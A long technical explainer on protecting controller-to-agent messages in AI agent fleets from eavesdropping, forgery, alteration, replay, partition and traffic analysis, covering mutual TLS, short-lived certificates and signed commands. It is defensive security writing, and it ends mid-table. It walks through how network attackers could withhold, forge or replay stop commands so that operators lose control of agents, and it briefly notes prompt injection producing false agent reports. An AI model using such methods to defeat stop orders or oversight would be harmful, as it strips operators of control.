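# Securing messages between AI agents and their controllers against eavesdropping, forgery, replay and disconnection

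## What agents and controllers send each other, and what a network attacker can do

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as querying a database, changing files or paying an invoice. An organisation with many agents usually runs them on many machines and manages them over a network from a controller, a service that gives agents their tasks, limits and credentials, orders them to stop, and collects their reports. The controllers and the messages they exchange with agents form the control plane, which is separate from the work the agents do. Because those messages cross a network, anyone who controls part of it, such as a router, a proxy or a Wi-Fi access point, can try to interfere with them.

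Companies already sell control planes for agents. Microsoft (2025) announced Agent 365, which gives every agent in an organisation a unique ID, applies standard policy templates, and lets administrators quarantine an unsanctioned agent so that it cannot connect to other agents or to company resources. Research designs have similar parts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a control plane for "hundreds of agents" with a registry of identities, a policy engine, a store of traces, and a quarantine for single agents or whole classes. The registry in *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) also holds each agent's public key, so the recipient of a signed call can look up the key and check the signature.

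### The messages in each direction

The controller sends the agent commands, which start, change or end a piece of work, and policy updates, which change what the agent is allowed to do. It also sends stop orders and credentials, which the agent uses to prove its identity or its rights to other systems. The agent sends back reports on what it has done, requests for approval of actions it is not allowed to take alone, and periodic signals that it is still running, called heartbeats.

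Some controllers push a stop order to the agent as soon as an operator issues it, while others wait for the agent to ask. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a system in which the agent requests authorisation from a server before each action and proceeds only if the server approves. The request travels over mutual TLS, a version of Transport Layer Security (the internet's standard encryption protocol) in which both ends prove their identity. The server checks a kill switch on every request, so a stop takes effect at the agent's next action. The agent's credentials also expire within minutes. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that agents fit badly into older management systems because a model selects their actions at run time, so nobody can list them in advance, and because an agent may exist only for a single task. Both facts also make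 the link to the controller more valuable to an attacker, since the agent's behaviour depends less on its code and more on the limits and orders it receives over the network.

Take a controller with 500 agents. Agent A17 is running job 42, which deletes expired customer records. An operator notices that the job's selection rule is wrong and that current records are disappearing too, and has the controller send A17 the command "stop job 42". The message has eight fields:

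| Field | Value here | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Controller | Who issued the command |
| Recipient | A17 | Which of the 500 agents should obey it |
| Key identifier | K3 | Which key the receiver should use to check it |
| Epoch | 12 | The numbered period, shared by all the agents, in which it is valid |
| Nonce | A random number | A value used once, by which A17 can recognise a repeat |
| Time issued | 14:05:00 | When the controller made it |
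| Time of expiry | 14:06:00 | When A17 should begin to refuse it |
| Body | stop job 42 | What A17 should do |

The fields don't protect a message by themselves, because anyone can put "Controller" in the first one. If each agent also sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds, the controller receives about 17 heartbeats a second, or 1.44 million a day. The stop command is a single message amid this traffic.

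### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Anyone can compute a message's hash, but finding two messages with the same hash should be infeasible, so the hash works as a fingerprint. Changing 42 to 43 in a message, for example, gives an entirely different hash. A hash alone does little against an attacker on the network, who can alter the message and compute a new hash to match.

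Shared-key encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. It is fast, but both ends need the key beforehand, and anyone who has it can read everything it protects. If all 500 agents shared one key, any of them could read the orders meant for the others.

Public-key encryption gives each party a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with A17's public key, but only A17 holds the private key that decrypts it. E(X, M) denotes the message M encrypted with X's public key, and D(X, …) denotes decryption with X's private key, so D(X, E(X, M)) = M. Because anyone can encrypt a message for A17, strangers can send it secrets, but the encryption does not identify the sender.

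A message authentication code (MAC) supplies that evidence when two parties share a secret key. The sender computes a check value from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation and rejects the message if the values differ. Because either party could have computed the value, a MAC cannot settle a later dispute about which of them did. A digital signature can, because the sender makes it with a private key and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A controller can sign one policy update for all 500 agents, and none of them can forge the controller's signature.

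Checking a signature requires the right public key, and an attacker could supply a wrong one. A certificate guards against this by stating that a certain public key belongs to a certain name until a certain date, and it is signed by an authority that both parties trust. The authority needs some basis for signing. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the platform checks properties of the running agent that the agent cannot choose, such as where it runs and under which account, and uses them to issue a short-lived credential.

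### The attacker

The usual model of a network attacker comes from Dolev and Yao (1983), *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*. The paper distinguishes a passive eavesdropper, who taps the line and tries to decipher messages, from an active "saboteur", who obtains every message on the network and can block or replace any of them. The saboteur is also a legitimate user who can start a conversation with anyone, but cannot break the cryptography. The model assumes unbreakable encryption functions, a directory of public keys that nobody can tamper with, and private keys that only their owners know.

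In the example, the attacker can read, alter, inject, repeat or block any message between the controller and its agents. On a control plane that several organisations share, the attacker may even have their own registered agent. The attacker does not have A17's private key or the controller's. *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* calls this adversary much stronger than the usual one in distributed computing research, because every message between honest parties has to pass through the attacker. Few real attackers control that much of a network, but assuming that they do means an engineer need not guess which cable or router a real attacker controls.

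Dolev and Yao showed that such an attacker can learn a secret without breaking the cipher. Suppose A17 sends the controller C a database password M as E(C, M), with the sender's and recipient's names unencrypted beside it, and C confirms receipt by returning E(A17, M). The attacker Z intercepts the first message, replaces the name A17 with Z, and sends it on. C follows the protocol and replies to Z with E(Z, M), which Z decrypts. Encrypting the sender's name together with the password prevents this, and Dolev and Yao proved that the repaired exchange keeps M secret whatever the attacker does.

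They then added another layer of encryption around M, which looks like an improvement but made the exchange breakable again. Z records C's reply to A17, encrypts it again for A17 with the name Z attached, and sends it to A17 as the start of a new conversation. A17 removes the layers that only it can remove and returns the contents encrypted for Z. After two rounds of this, Z has M. The attack shows that intuition is a poor guide to whether a protocol is safe, and that cryptography should cover the stop command's sender and recipient fields as well as its body.

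Researchers still use the model for AI agents. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave an attacker essentially the same powers over four protocols through which agents buy things, and used a program called Tamarin to search for message sequences that break a stated security property. It assumed sound cryptography and secure keys, and still reported 40 previously undocumented findings. Nearly all deployed systems use respectable ciphers, and the errors lie in information the messages omit or checks the receiver fails to make.

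The threat model should also include an observer who only notes that, for example, 300 bytes went from the controller to A17 at 14:05. The Dolev-Yao model omits this observer because it represents a message's contents but not its length or duration. Such an observer is hard to detect because they send nothing and decrypt nothing, and their position is far easier to obtain than the saboteur's.

### The attacks on "stop job 42"

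Eavesdropping is the simplest attack. It violates confidentiality, the property that only the intended parties can read a message, and encryption defends against it. Someone who reads the stop command learns that A17 runs job 42 and that the operator wants it ended, which may be less useful to an attacker than other messages on the same link. A policy update lists what an agent may do without approval, so an attacker who reads it learns which limits to stay under. Many credentials work for anyone who presents them, so an eavesdropper who copies one can use it until it expires, which is one reason to make credentials expire within minutes.

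In a man-in-the-middle attack, each end connects to the attacker as if to the other end. Encryption doesn't help, because A17 encrypts its messages for the attacker, who decrypts them, reads or changes them, and encrypts them again for the controller. The attacker can pass everything along unchanged for most of the day, then withhold "stop job 42" when it arrives and send back a report that the job has ended. The operator's screen shows the job as stopped while A17 keeps deleting records. To prevent this, each end has to prove its identity before the other sends anything that matters, as in mutual TLS.

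Forgery, a breach of authenticity, means making a message that the receiver accepts as coming from someone who did not send it. If A17 accepts commands based only on the sender field, an attacker can forge them without hijacking an established connection. The attacker can then stop any job or send a policy update that lifts A17's limits. An attacker can also forge messages in the other direction, misleading the human operator with a false report or approval request.

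An attacker can also alter a genuine message, which violates its integrity. Encryption alone may not prevent this. With some encryption methods, flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the original message, and in the common encoding of text the characters 2 and 3 differ by one bit. An attacker who knows the position of the job number can therefore change "stop job 42" to "stop job 43" without being able to read the message. The wrong job then stops, and the deletions continue. A MAC or a signature over all eight fields exposes the change. It also exposes a message forged from scratch, provided the attacker does not have the key.

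Neither helps against replay, in which the attacker delivers a genuine message again, later or to another receiver. Suppose the first stop command works, the operator corrects the selection rule and restarts job 42, and the attacker then sends A17 the recorded command. The signature is valid because the controller made it, so the job stops again. The attacker can repeat this as often as they like without being able to read the message, as long as they can guess its effect. Other replays do more harm. An old policy update can restore limits that the operator has since tightened, and old heartbeats can make a dead agent look alive. In each case the receiver lacks freshness, the assurance that the message was made recently, or for this exchange, and that the receiver has not already accepted it. The nonce, the epoch and the two times in the message are there to provide this assurance, if A17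 checks them. Some control planes put a similar check at the system on which the agent acts. *KedgeFlow* (2026), for example, provides for "fencing", which rejects requests with stale sequence numbers.

A partition is a break in the network, accidental or deliberate, that removes availability by stopping the agent and controller from reaching each other. An attacker who can block messages can keep a stop command from reaching A17 without understanding or altering it. The controller then receives no reply and cannot tell whether A17 missed the command, obeyed it but the reply was lost, or crashed. A subtler attack is to delay the command. If the attacker holds it for ten minutes, A17 rejects it because it has expired, which is the right way to treat a stale command but leaves the job running.

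Cryptography cannot deliver a message over a cut link, so a designer can only choose what the agent does while it is disconnected. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, an agent that cannot get an answer cannot act, so cutting the link stops its work rather than letting it act unsupervised. They list this as a drawback of the design, because agents are refused permission whenever the control plane fails. It also gives an attacker a way to stop all 500 agents at once. A compromise is to give each agent a lease, which is permission to act that expires unless the controller renews it in time.

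In traffic analysis, an attacker compromises the privacy of traffic patterns by drawing inferences from the size, timing, direction and endpoints of messages, without decrypting or changing them. Agents send the controller heartbeats of equal length at regular intervals, so an encrypted message of a different length, going the other way and off schedule, stands out. The observer learns that the controller has intervened with A17, and can guess what the order was if A17's database traffic drops a second later. An attacker who recognises stop commands by their size can also block only those and let the heartbeats through, so that the connection appears normal. Padding messages to a common length and sending them on a fixed schedule reduces what the observer can infer, but uses more bandwidth and adds delay.

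### Recognition among practitioners

OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, includes these threats in its Top 10 for AI agents, released on 9 December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). The seventh entry, ASI07, is "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by the project's co-lead (Sotiropoulos, 2026), describes it as the risk that others can spoof, alter or replay messages between agents. The slides trace this risk to systems that pass plans and results over internal channels without checking integrity or sender. In their example, an attacker copies the descriptor an agent uses to advertise itself and registers a fake peer. Other agents accept the fake and send it their coordination messages, which lets the attacker intercept or change privileged instructions. The slides recommend message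 signing and mutual authentication. The example uses Agent2Agent, one of four agent protocols in which *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* identified twelve protocol-level risks (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026).

ASI07 concerns messages between agents, but the same weaknesses exist when one end is a controller, and the consequences are probably worse, given what a controller may order. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, OWASP's launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), asserts that "Spoofed inter-agent messages misdirected entire clusters". However, it names a known exploit or incident for only six of the ten entries, and ASI07 is not among them. The entry is good evidence that practitioners expect such attacks, but weak evidence of how often they happen.

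### A compromised agent or controller

A compromised agent or controller lies outside this attacker model. Dolev and Yao assumed that private keys stay with their owners, but an intruder who has taken over A17 has its keys and can send false reports with valid signatures and fresh nonces. False reports also carry valid signatures and fresh nonces if the intruder instead manipulates the model through text it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Jiang and colleagues went beyond this attacker model by treating the agent itself as untrusted. They examined whether a payment protocol stays safe when the agent requests things its user never wanted.

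A compromised controller is worse, since it can give all 500 agents genuine orders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls the control plane the highest-value target in the system. The protections it prescribes are all separate from the network link: approval by several people for policy changes, a log that nobody can alter, and administrator rights that exist only while someone needs them.

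Honest parties can also do damage over a secure link. *KedgeFlow* describes a service that runs on three machines and needs at least two of them. Two agents each get permission to take a different machine offline. Each permission is genuine and reasonable when issued, but when both agents act, only one machine is left running and the service goes down.

For the attacker on the network, the attacks match up with properties and defences as follows.

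| Attack | Effect on "stop job 42" | Property violated | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | An outsider reads the command | Confidentiality | Encryption |
| Man-in-the-middle | The attacker withholds the command and reports the job stopped | Authenticity of the connection, and with it confidentiality and integrity | Mutual TLS |
| Forgery | A17 obeys a command the controller never sent | Authenticity | Digital signature or MAC |
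| Alteration | A17 stops job 43 instead | Integrity | Digital signature or MAC over every field |
| Replay | The restarted job stops again | Freshness | Nonce with a record of those already accepted, expiry time, epoch |
| Partition or delay | The command arrives late or never | Availability | Leases and safe behaviour when cut off; alternative routes |
| Traffic analysis | An observer infers that the controller has intervened | Privacy of traffic patterns | Padding and fixed sending schedules |

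## Setting up TLS so that both ends are authenticated

TLS starts with a handshake that identifies the ends and gives them shared keys. A record protocol then uses those keys to encrypt and check everything they send. The current specification of version 1.3 is RFC 9846, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), published in July 2026. It replaces RFC 8446, which older guides cite, but keeps the version number and works with existing software. It also tightens some rules, for example by forbidding TLS 1.0 and 1.1 altogether.

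### The handshake between A17 and its controller

Suppose A17 opens the connection, which makes it the client and the controller the server. They exchange these messages:

1. **ClientHello.** A17 sends 32 random bytes, the TLS versions and algorithms it supports, and a key share, which is the public half of a key pair it has made for this connection only.
2. **ServerHello.** The controller chooses a version and algorithms, and sends 32 random bytes and a key share of its own. Both ends can now compute the same secret, and they encrypt everything from here on.
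3. **CertificateRequest.** The controller asks A17 for a certificate. Ordinary TLS omits this message.
4. **Certificate.** The controller sends its certificate.
5. **CertificateVerify.** The controller signs a hash of the whole handshake so far, using the private key that matches the certificate. This proves that it possesses the key.
6. **Finished.** The controller sends a MAC over the handshake, made with a key derived from the shared secret. This ties the identity it has just proved to the secret.
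7. **A17's reply.** A17 checks all this and sends its own Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished.

The key shares usually come from a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens. Both know a prime p and a number g. A17 picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The controller picks b and sends g^b mod p. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, modulo p, and both get g^(ab) mod p. With p = 23 and g = 5, A17 might pick 6 and send 8, while the controller picks 15 and sends 19. A17 then computes 19^6 mod 23, the controller computes 8^15 mod 23, and both get 2. An eavesdropper could find secrets this small by trial, but not with the huge numbers or elliptic curves that TLS uses. If both ends erase their secrets afterwards, someone who steals the controller's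 private key a year later still can't decrypt a recording of the connection. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy.

Neither end encrypts with the shared secret directly. Both put it through HKDF, a function that derives keys using a hash, to get a main secret. They then combine the main secret with a label and a hash of the handshake:

- secret for A17's traffic = Derive(main secret, "c ap traffic", hash of ClientHello to the controller's Finished)
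- secret for the controller's traffic = Derive(main secret, "s ap traffic", the same hash)

Each of these yields an encryption key and a starting value called an initialisation vector. The hash covers both sets of random bytes, so every connection has new keys. Since the two directions have different keys, an attacker can't send the controller's messages back to it as if they came from A17.

Suppose the attacker Z sits between A17 and the controller. Z answers A17's ClientHello with its own key share and opens a separate connection to the controller, so it shares one secret with A17 and another with the controller. The attack has worked so far, but Z must now send A17 a certificate. If Z sends its own, A17 rejects it, because no authority that A17 trusts has certified Z under the controller's name. Z can instead send the controller's real certificate, which the controller gives to anyone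 who connects.

The attack then fails at CertificateVerify. Z would have to sign a hash of the messages that A17 has sent and received, including Z's own key share, and Z doesn't have the controller's private key. Forwarding the controller's signature from the other connection doesn't help, because it covers different random bytes and key shares. A17 finds that the signature doesn't match and ends the handshake with a decrypt_error alert. Z could avoid this by passing on both original key shares unchanged, but then it can't compute the secret and can only relay or block traffic it can't read.

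### What mutual TLS adds

Ordinary TLS authenticates only the server. This suits a website that serves anyone and has customers log in later. On a control plane, A17 could verify that it had reached its controller, but the controller could not verify who had connected. An attacker could connect, write "A17" in the sender field and collect the policies and credentials meant for A17.

Some systems have the agent prove its identity by sending a string called a token. Anyone who copies the token can impersonate the agent, so SPIFFE, an open standard for giving identities to software, recommends certificates wherever possible. In mutual TLS, A17 signs the handshake with a private key that it never sends, and the signature isn't valid in any other connection. A17 authenticates the controller before sending its own certificate, which is encrypted, so an observer doesn't learn A17's name from the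 handshake.

Mutual TLS protects the controller only if an operator configures it strictly. The standard allows a server to continue when the client sends no certificate, or one from an unknown authority, and to treat the client as unauthenticated. Many servers therefore have one setting that requests a client certificate and another that requires it, and the controller should use the one that requires it. A server may also send data straight after its own Finished message, before it has received the client's certificate, so the controller should hold back commands and credentials until it has checked A17's reply. A17 cannot tell from TLS whether the controller accepted its certificate, so the controller should confirm this in its first message.

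A successful handshake authenticates the connecting agent's name, but the controller's software still has to check that the sender field of each message matches it. Otherwise agent A18 can connect with its own valid certificate and submit reports as A17.

### Short-lived certificates for agents

Installing certificates by hand is impractical with 500 agents, some of which exist for a single task. Workload identity systems such as SPIFFE issue them automatically. A service on the same machine works out which program is requesting a certificate, so agents don't need passwords, which would also have to be installed on each one.

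The SPIFFE standard gives each program a name, such as spiffe://example.com/agent/a17, and puts it in a certificate. SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* requires exactly one such name per certificate, because several would complicate auditing and access decisions. To get its certificate, A17 calls the local service without presenting a credential. The service identifies the caller from evidence the caller doesn't supply, such as its account, as the platform does in Oswal and Cadeddu's system. In SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, a component called the SPIRE agent (not an AI agent) identifies callers using signals from the platform, according to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*.

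The service returns a certificate, its private key and a trust bundle, which is the set of authority certificates A17 needs to check other certificates. A17 keeps the connection to the service open, and the service sends a complete new set whenever something changes. SPIFFE tells programs to treat anything missing from the new set as withdrawn. It also suggests staggering large updates, since 500 agents reloading at once could all be briefly unavailable.

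With this arrangement, A17's identity depends on the machine it runs on. Anyone who controls the operating system can obtain A17's certificate, and two agents that the local service cannot distinguish get the same name. An operator who wants to address A17 alone must therefore run it under its own account or in its own container.

The certificates are short-lived because revoking them early is difficult. An authority can revoke a certificate, but the controller has to learn of this from a published list or by asking a server, and *workload identity in a hurry*, a 2026 blog post, describes both methods as slow and unreliable. A certificate that lasts an hour becomes useless to a thief once it expires, even if nobody notices the theft.

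Expiry only affects new handshakes, though, so a connection that is already open can outlive the certificate. Session resumption also lets an agent stay connected after expiry, because the server gives the client a ticket for reconnecting later without a certificate. A ticket can last seven days, and each resumed connection can produce another, so an agent could in principle stay connected indefinitely with one expired certificate. Rescorla recommends limits that take the certificate's lifetime into account. For a control plane, it is simpler to turn resumption off and have the controller close each connection when the agent's certificate expires. With hourly certificates, 500 agents would then make a trivial load of one full handshake about every seven seconds.

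### Public authority, private authority or pinned keys

Each end also needs a rule for which certificates to accept. It can accept those signed by a public certificate authority, which operating systems and browsers trust by default. An organisation can instead run a private authority that only its own machines trust. With pinned keys, A17 stores the controller's public key and rejects any other, even if an authority has signed a certificate for it.

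| Basis of trust | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Public authority | Outside partners' software trusts it already, and a specialist guards the signing key | It mainly certifies internet domain names, which agents rarely have, and any public authority could wrongly certify the controller's name |
| Private authority | It can name individual agents and issue certificates that last minutes | The organisation must guard the signing key, and anyone who steals it can impersonate the controller and every agent |
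| Pinned keys | No authority's mistake can mislead A17 | Each new key must reach every agent before the controller uses it, and losing the old key too soon locks all 500 out |

A private authority is the best default for a fleet of this size. If the controller pinned every agent's key and each agent changed its key hourly, the controller would need 12,000 updates a day. It is more practical for agents to pin the controller's key, because there is only one controller and its key can stay the same for months. A17 can require the controller to have both a certificate from the private authority and a key on a short list, which should include a spare that the organisation keeps offline. A public authority makes sense for a controller that other organisations' agents connect to. Even then, a private authority can certify the agents, because each end chooses separately which authorities to trust.

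An organisation can try to limit the damage from a stolen signing key by restricting the names the key is valid for. The SPIFFE standard describes such restrictions as desirable but advises caution, because software that doesn't support them rejects the certificates.

### How authentication fails, and how each failure shows

The worst configuration errors produce no error message, because the connection works.

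Suppose a developer meets a certificate error during testing, tells A17's software to skip the checks, and forgets to turn them back on. A17 accepts any certificate, so Z can present its own and sign the handshake with its own key. The link is still encrypted and looks normal. The fault appears only if someone offers A17 a certificate from an unknown authority. A correct client would refuse it, normally with an unknown_ca alert, but A17 connects. Expired certificates are much easier to notice, because agents lose their connection to the control plane with certificate_expired alerts. An operator under pressure to reconnect the agents may be tempted to turn the checks off.

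A17 may also check who issued a certificate but not whose name is on it. This is especially dangerous with a private authority, because all 500 agents have certificates from it. A certificate can state whether its holder may act as a client, a server or both, but a SPIFFE certificate that includes this field must allow both. A18's certificate would therefore pass as a server's, and only the name check prevents A18 from posing as the controller and giving A17 orders. A17 can log the name on every certificate it accepts, and any name other than the controller's is a sign of this fault.

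If an attacker, Z, steals a private key or tricks an authority into issuing a certificate in someone else's name, the handshake succeeds and TLS raises no alert. The signs are indirect: two simultaneous connections as A17, a connection from a network where A17 doesn't run, or a certificate in the authority's records that no agent requested. With A17's key, Z can impersonate A17 but not the controller. With the controller's key, Z can give A17 orders but can't connect to the real controller as A17, because mutual TLS requires A17's key for that. The controller would therefore see A17 go silent. Under ordinary TLS, Z could relay messages between them, and the controller would see no interruption.

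An attacker may also try to make both ends use an older version of TLS with known weaknesses. Z deletes version 1.3 from the list in A17's ClientHello, so the controller chooses 1.2, as it would for an out-of-date client. To expose this, a controller that supports 1.3 but negotiates 1.2 must end its 32 random bytes with a fixed marker, the letters DOWNGRD followed by a byte with the value 1. Since A17 supports 1.3, the marker shows that someone has interfered, and A17 aborts with an illegal_parameter alert. The controller signs the random bytes, so Z can't remove the marker unnoticed, except in some old modes of 1.2 that lack this signature. An organisation that runs both ends can avoid the problem by allowing only 1.3, so that an attempted downgrade makes the connection fail.

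TLS offers no protection if A17's software responds to a failed connection by trying again without encryption, because Z can trigger the retry by blocking the handshake. Someone monitoring the network would then see readable control messages, or control traffic with no ClientHello before it. Removing the unencrypted option from both ends prevents this, so that blocking TLS disconnects A17 but doesn't expose it.

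### Replay within a connection and across connections

After the handshake, TLS divides the data into records of up to 16,384 bytes. It encrypts each one with a method that also detects any change, which defeats the bit-flipping attack on the job number. Each end keeps separate counts of the records it sends and receives, starting from zero. The sender combines its count with the initialisation vector to form the encryption nonce, a value that must differ for every record under the same key. The count isn't sent with the record, so the receiver computes the same nonce from its own count.

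Suppose "stop job 42" is record 7 from the controller, and Z copies it and sends it again. Record 8 is due next, so A17 tries to decrypt the copy with the nonce for record 8. Decryption fails, and A17 closes the connection with a bad_record_mac alert. The same happens if Z removes record 7 and lets record 8 through, or swaps the two. The copy also fails to decrypt in a later connection because the keys are different.

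The record count can't stop Z from withholding record 7 and everything after it. Each end sends a close_notify message when it has finished sending, so if the connection breaks without one, A17 should assume it may have missed something. Z can also force a break at any time by inserting a single bad record. TLS also doesn't remove duplicates that the controller creates by resending a command when no reply arrives.

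This protection against replay does not cover early data, also called 0-RTT (zero round-trip time) data. TLS 1.3 lets a client that has connected before send early data along with its ClientHello, before the server replies. Ordinary traffic keys depend on the server's new random bytes, but the key for early data depends only on the ClientHello and a secret from an earlier connection. If Z copies the ClientHello and the early data and sends both to the server again, the server derives the same key and can decrypt the copy.

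Only the client can send early data, so A17's reports and requests for approval are at risk when A17 opens the connection, and the controller's commands are at risk when the controller opens it to push orders to an agent or a gateway. Suppose the controller sends "stop job 42" as early data to a gateway that runs on four servers. Rescorla requires each server to accept the early data from a given handshake at most once, but only recommends that the servers share a record of what they have accepted. Without a shared record, Z can send copies to the other three servers, and the gateway passes on four stop commands. If the gateway still accepts the ticket, Z can also hold back a copy until the operator has corrected and restarted job 42, then send it to stop the job again.

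The specification forbids clients to send anything unsafe to repeat as early data, and TLS software must leave the feature off unless an application enables it. A control plane should keep it off. Early data saves one round trip, typically some tens of milliseconds, and a controller that keeps its connections open saves that time anyway.

### Where TLS protection ends

TLS protects a single connection, and the path from controller to agent often consists of several. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) gives the example of an application behind a gateway that ends the TLS connection. The gateway decrypts each message, reads it and encrypts it again for the next connection, so TLS cannot guarantee that the message arrives as the sender wrote it. A load balancer that only forwards encrypted bytes leaves TLS intact from end to end, but one that reads requests to route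 them has to decrypt them first.

Standard advice leads organisations to build such paths. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, part of a security guide for AI systems, recommends mutual TLS between parties, a gateway as the single point of entry, and message queues for communication at scale. Each recommendation is reasonable, but when they are combined, mutual TLS authenticates the gateway and the queue to their neighbours and no longer authenticates the controller to A17.

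In such a system, "stop job 42" takes this path:

```
Controller ==TLS 1==> Gateway ==TLS 2==> Queue ==TLS 3==> A17
                      [bare]             [bare]
                         |
                         +--> Log [bare copy]
```

| Place | State of the message | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Controller to gateway | Encrypted | Nobody on the network, though an attacker there can block it |
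| Gateway | Bare in memory | The gateway's administrators, or an intruder there |
| Gateway's log | Bare copy on disk | Anyone who can write to the log, but changing the copy doesn't change the command |
| Gateway to queue | Encrypted | Nobody on the network, though an attacker there can block it |
| Queue | Bare to the queue service until A17 collects it | The queue's administrators, an intruder there, or anyone with permission to remove and add messages |
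| Queue to A17 | Encrypted | Nobody on the network, though an attacker there can block it |

The queue is probably the weakest point, because messages stay there longest and many programs may have permission to write to it. If A18 has that permission, it can add a forged "stop job 42" message without breaking into anything. Many queue services encrypt stored messages, which protects them from someone who steals the disk but not from anyone the service decrypts them for. The log is mainly a risk to secrecy. If the gateway records whole messages, it also records the credentials the controller sends to agents, which may still be valid when someone reads them.

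Reports from A17 to the controller have the same problem in reverse. If they pass through a gateway, the controller's TLS connection shows only that the gateway sent them, so the gateway has to add a note naming the agent each report came from. Anyone who controls the gateway can write that note. According to SPIFFE, tokens may be the only option behind such a proxy or load balancer, despite the risk of replay, because the proxy can forward a token but not the proof of identity from a TLS handshake.

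If a queue administrator changes the command to "stop job 43", all three TLS connections still work and A17 cannot detect the change. To detect it, A17 needs the controller to sign the command itself and send the signature with it through the gateway and the queue.

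## Signing messages against forgery and alteration

Once the controller signs "stop job 42", the gateway and the queue can still read or lose the command, but they can't alter it without A17 detecting the change. When signing fails to protect a system, the cause is usually what the sender signed or what the receiver didn't check, and rarely the algorithm.

### Signing and checking the command

A signature covers a string of bytes, and the same message can be written as many different strings. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, fields can come in any order, with or without spaces between them, and one program may write the epoch as 12 where another writes 12.0. If the gateway parses the command and writes it out again with different formatting, the signature no longer matches and A17 rejects a genuine command.

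A worse problem arises if one string can stand for two messages. If the controller joins the fields end to end, epoch 12 followed by nonce 5081 gives 125081, and so does epoch 125 followed by nonce 081. An attacker who keeps the command until epoch 125 can move the boundary between the two fields and deliver the command with a valid signature and a nonce that A17 has never seen. Only the expiry time would then stop it.

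One remedy is a canonical encoding, which allows exactly one way to write each message. RFC 8785 defines one for JSON, and *HDP* (2026), a protocol that records how a person's authority passes from one agent to the next, signs messages in that form. But the receiver has to parse a message to rebuild its canonical form, so it runs a parser on bytes that may come from an attacker. Another remedy is for the gateway and the queue to forward the signed bytes unchanged, so that A17 checks the signature against exactly what it received. This fails if anything on the path rewrites the bytes, as web proxies often do, but an organisation that runs its own gateway can prevent that.

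A simple encoding for the package puts the length of each field, in bytes, before the field:

```
24  control-plane command v1
10  Controller
 3  A17
 2  K3
 8  12
16  (random nonce)
 8  14:05:00
 8  14:06:00
11  stop job 42
```

The first line is a label for the signature's purpose, added to the eight fields. The epoch and the times are binary integers, and the times include the date. With two bytes for each length, the package comes to 108 bytes. A signature from Ed25519, a widely used algorithm, adds 64 bytes.

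A17 then works through these steps:

1. It reads the key identifier, K3, and looks it up in its own list of keys. The entry gives the public key, the algorithm, the key's owner and the purposes for which A17 accepts it. If K3 isn't on the list, A17 discards the message.
2. It checks the signature against the 108 bytes. If the check fails, A17 discards the message and logs the failure.
3. It parses the fields, and rejects the message if a field is missing or bytes are left over.
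4. It confirms that the label says "command", that the sender owns K3 and that the recipient is A17.
5. It checks the epoch, the times and the nonce.
6. It stops job 42.

Parsers are complicated and often have bugs. This order of steps keeps an attacker without the controller's key from reaching the parser in step 3. The attacker can reach only the few lines of code that find the key identifier.

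A17 should take the algorithm from its own list and never from the message. Backman and colleagues describe an attack on software that uses the algorithm named in the message. The attacker relabels the message as carrying a MAC, and computes the MAC using the controller's public key as if it were a shared secret. The receiver looks up the same public key, repeats the computation and gets the same value. Since everyone knows the public key, anyone can forge commands.

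### What unforgeability promises

Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme through a game. A referee makes a key pair and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker may ask for signatures on any messages, m₁ to m_q, and may choose each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The attacker wins by producing a message m* and a signature σ* such that

Verify(public key, m*, σ*) = valid, and m* is not among m₁, …, m_q.

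A signature scheme is unforgeable under chosen-message attack if an attacker with feasible computing power, who can obtain signatures on messages of their choice, has at most a negligible chance of forging a signature on any other message. The best published attack on Ed25519 using a non-quantum computer takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps.

The definition is demanding because forging any m* counts, even gibberish, so a designer doesn't have to guess which forgeries would be useful. Letting the attacker choose messages is also realistic, since someone with permission to run test jobs can get the controller to sign hundreds of commands. In a scheme that meets the definition, none of those signatures helps them forge "stop job 42".

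The guarantee does not cover replay, because delivering one of the q messages a second time doesn't count as a forgery. It also does not cover a stolen key or a controller tricked into signing the wrong command. Some schemes let an outsider turn a valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message, so A17 should recognise repeats by the nonce and not by the signature.

### MACs and signatures compared

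A good MAC offers a similar guarantee against anyone who lacks the shared key, and is much faster. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), which describes a signed registry for AI software packages, measured 33 microseconds to make an Ed25519 signature and 41 to check one. A MAC on a message this short takes about a microsecond.

The difference hardly matters to a controller that receives 17 heartbeats a second, because checking all their signatures takes less than a millisecond of processor time per second. Other software can be far slower. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) reported 2.5 milliseconds per signature check, about 60 times as long, in a system that guards agents' payments. Even at that speed, checking the heartbeats would use about 4% of one processor core.

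Speed matters more for equipment that handles every packet on a network. *Lacan* (2026), a design for anonymous networks whose users stay accountable, avoids public-key operations on individual data packets. Each machine on the path uses about 10,000 processor cycles per packet, roughly four orders of magnitude fewer than it uses to set up the path. The set-up probably involves much more than an ordinary signature, so the ratio overstates the difference in speed between a signature and a MAC.

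| | MAC | Ed25519 signature |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 1 microsecond | 33 microseconds to make, 41 to check |
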